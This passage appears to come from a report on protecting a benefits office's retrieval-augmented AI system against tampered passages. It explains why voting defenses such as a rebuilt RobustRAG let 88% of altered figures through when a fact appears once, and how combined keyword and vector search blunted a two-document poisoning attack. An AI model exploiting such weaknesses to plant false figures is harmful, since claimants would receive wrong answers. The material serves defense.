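Voting has a more basic weakness for the benefits office, because the savings limit may appear in only one of its 1,024 passages. If someone changes that passage, the other four in the prompt won't contain the limit, so they can't outvote it. Patil rebuilt RobustRAG from its published description and found this weakness in a separate test, where 88% of 100 altered figures got past the rebuilt version. The original might do somewhat better, but it would also have no competing evidence to use.

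The search method can also make some attacks harder. In *Semantic Chameleon*, 38% of searches that used vectors alone retrieved both planted documents, but no search that combined vectors with keywords did. The combined search helps against attacks that need both documents, but the result doesn't show that it would stop a single false passage.

Voting is better suited to a system that searches the open web, where many sites may cover the same fact and no official can sign them all. Even there, one person can publish the same false claim on several pages, so the system should count independent sources rather than pages.

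The office could make voting useful by stating each important limit in three passages and having a different official approve each one. A single dishonest official could then not change the result. The ministry's missing zero would still go unnoticed if all three officials copied the limit from the same announcement, so at least one should check it against the regulation.
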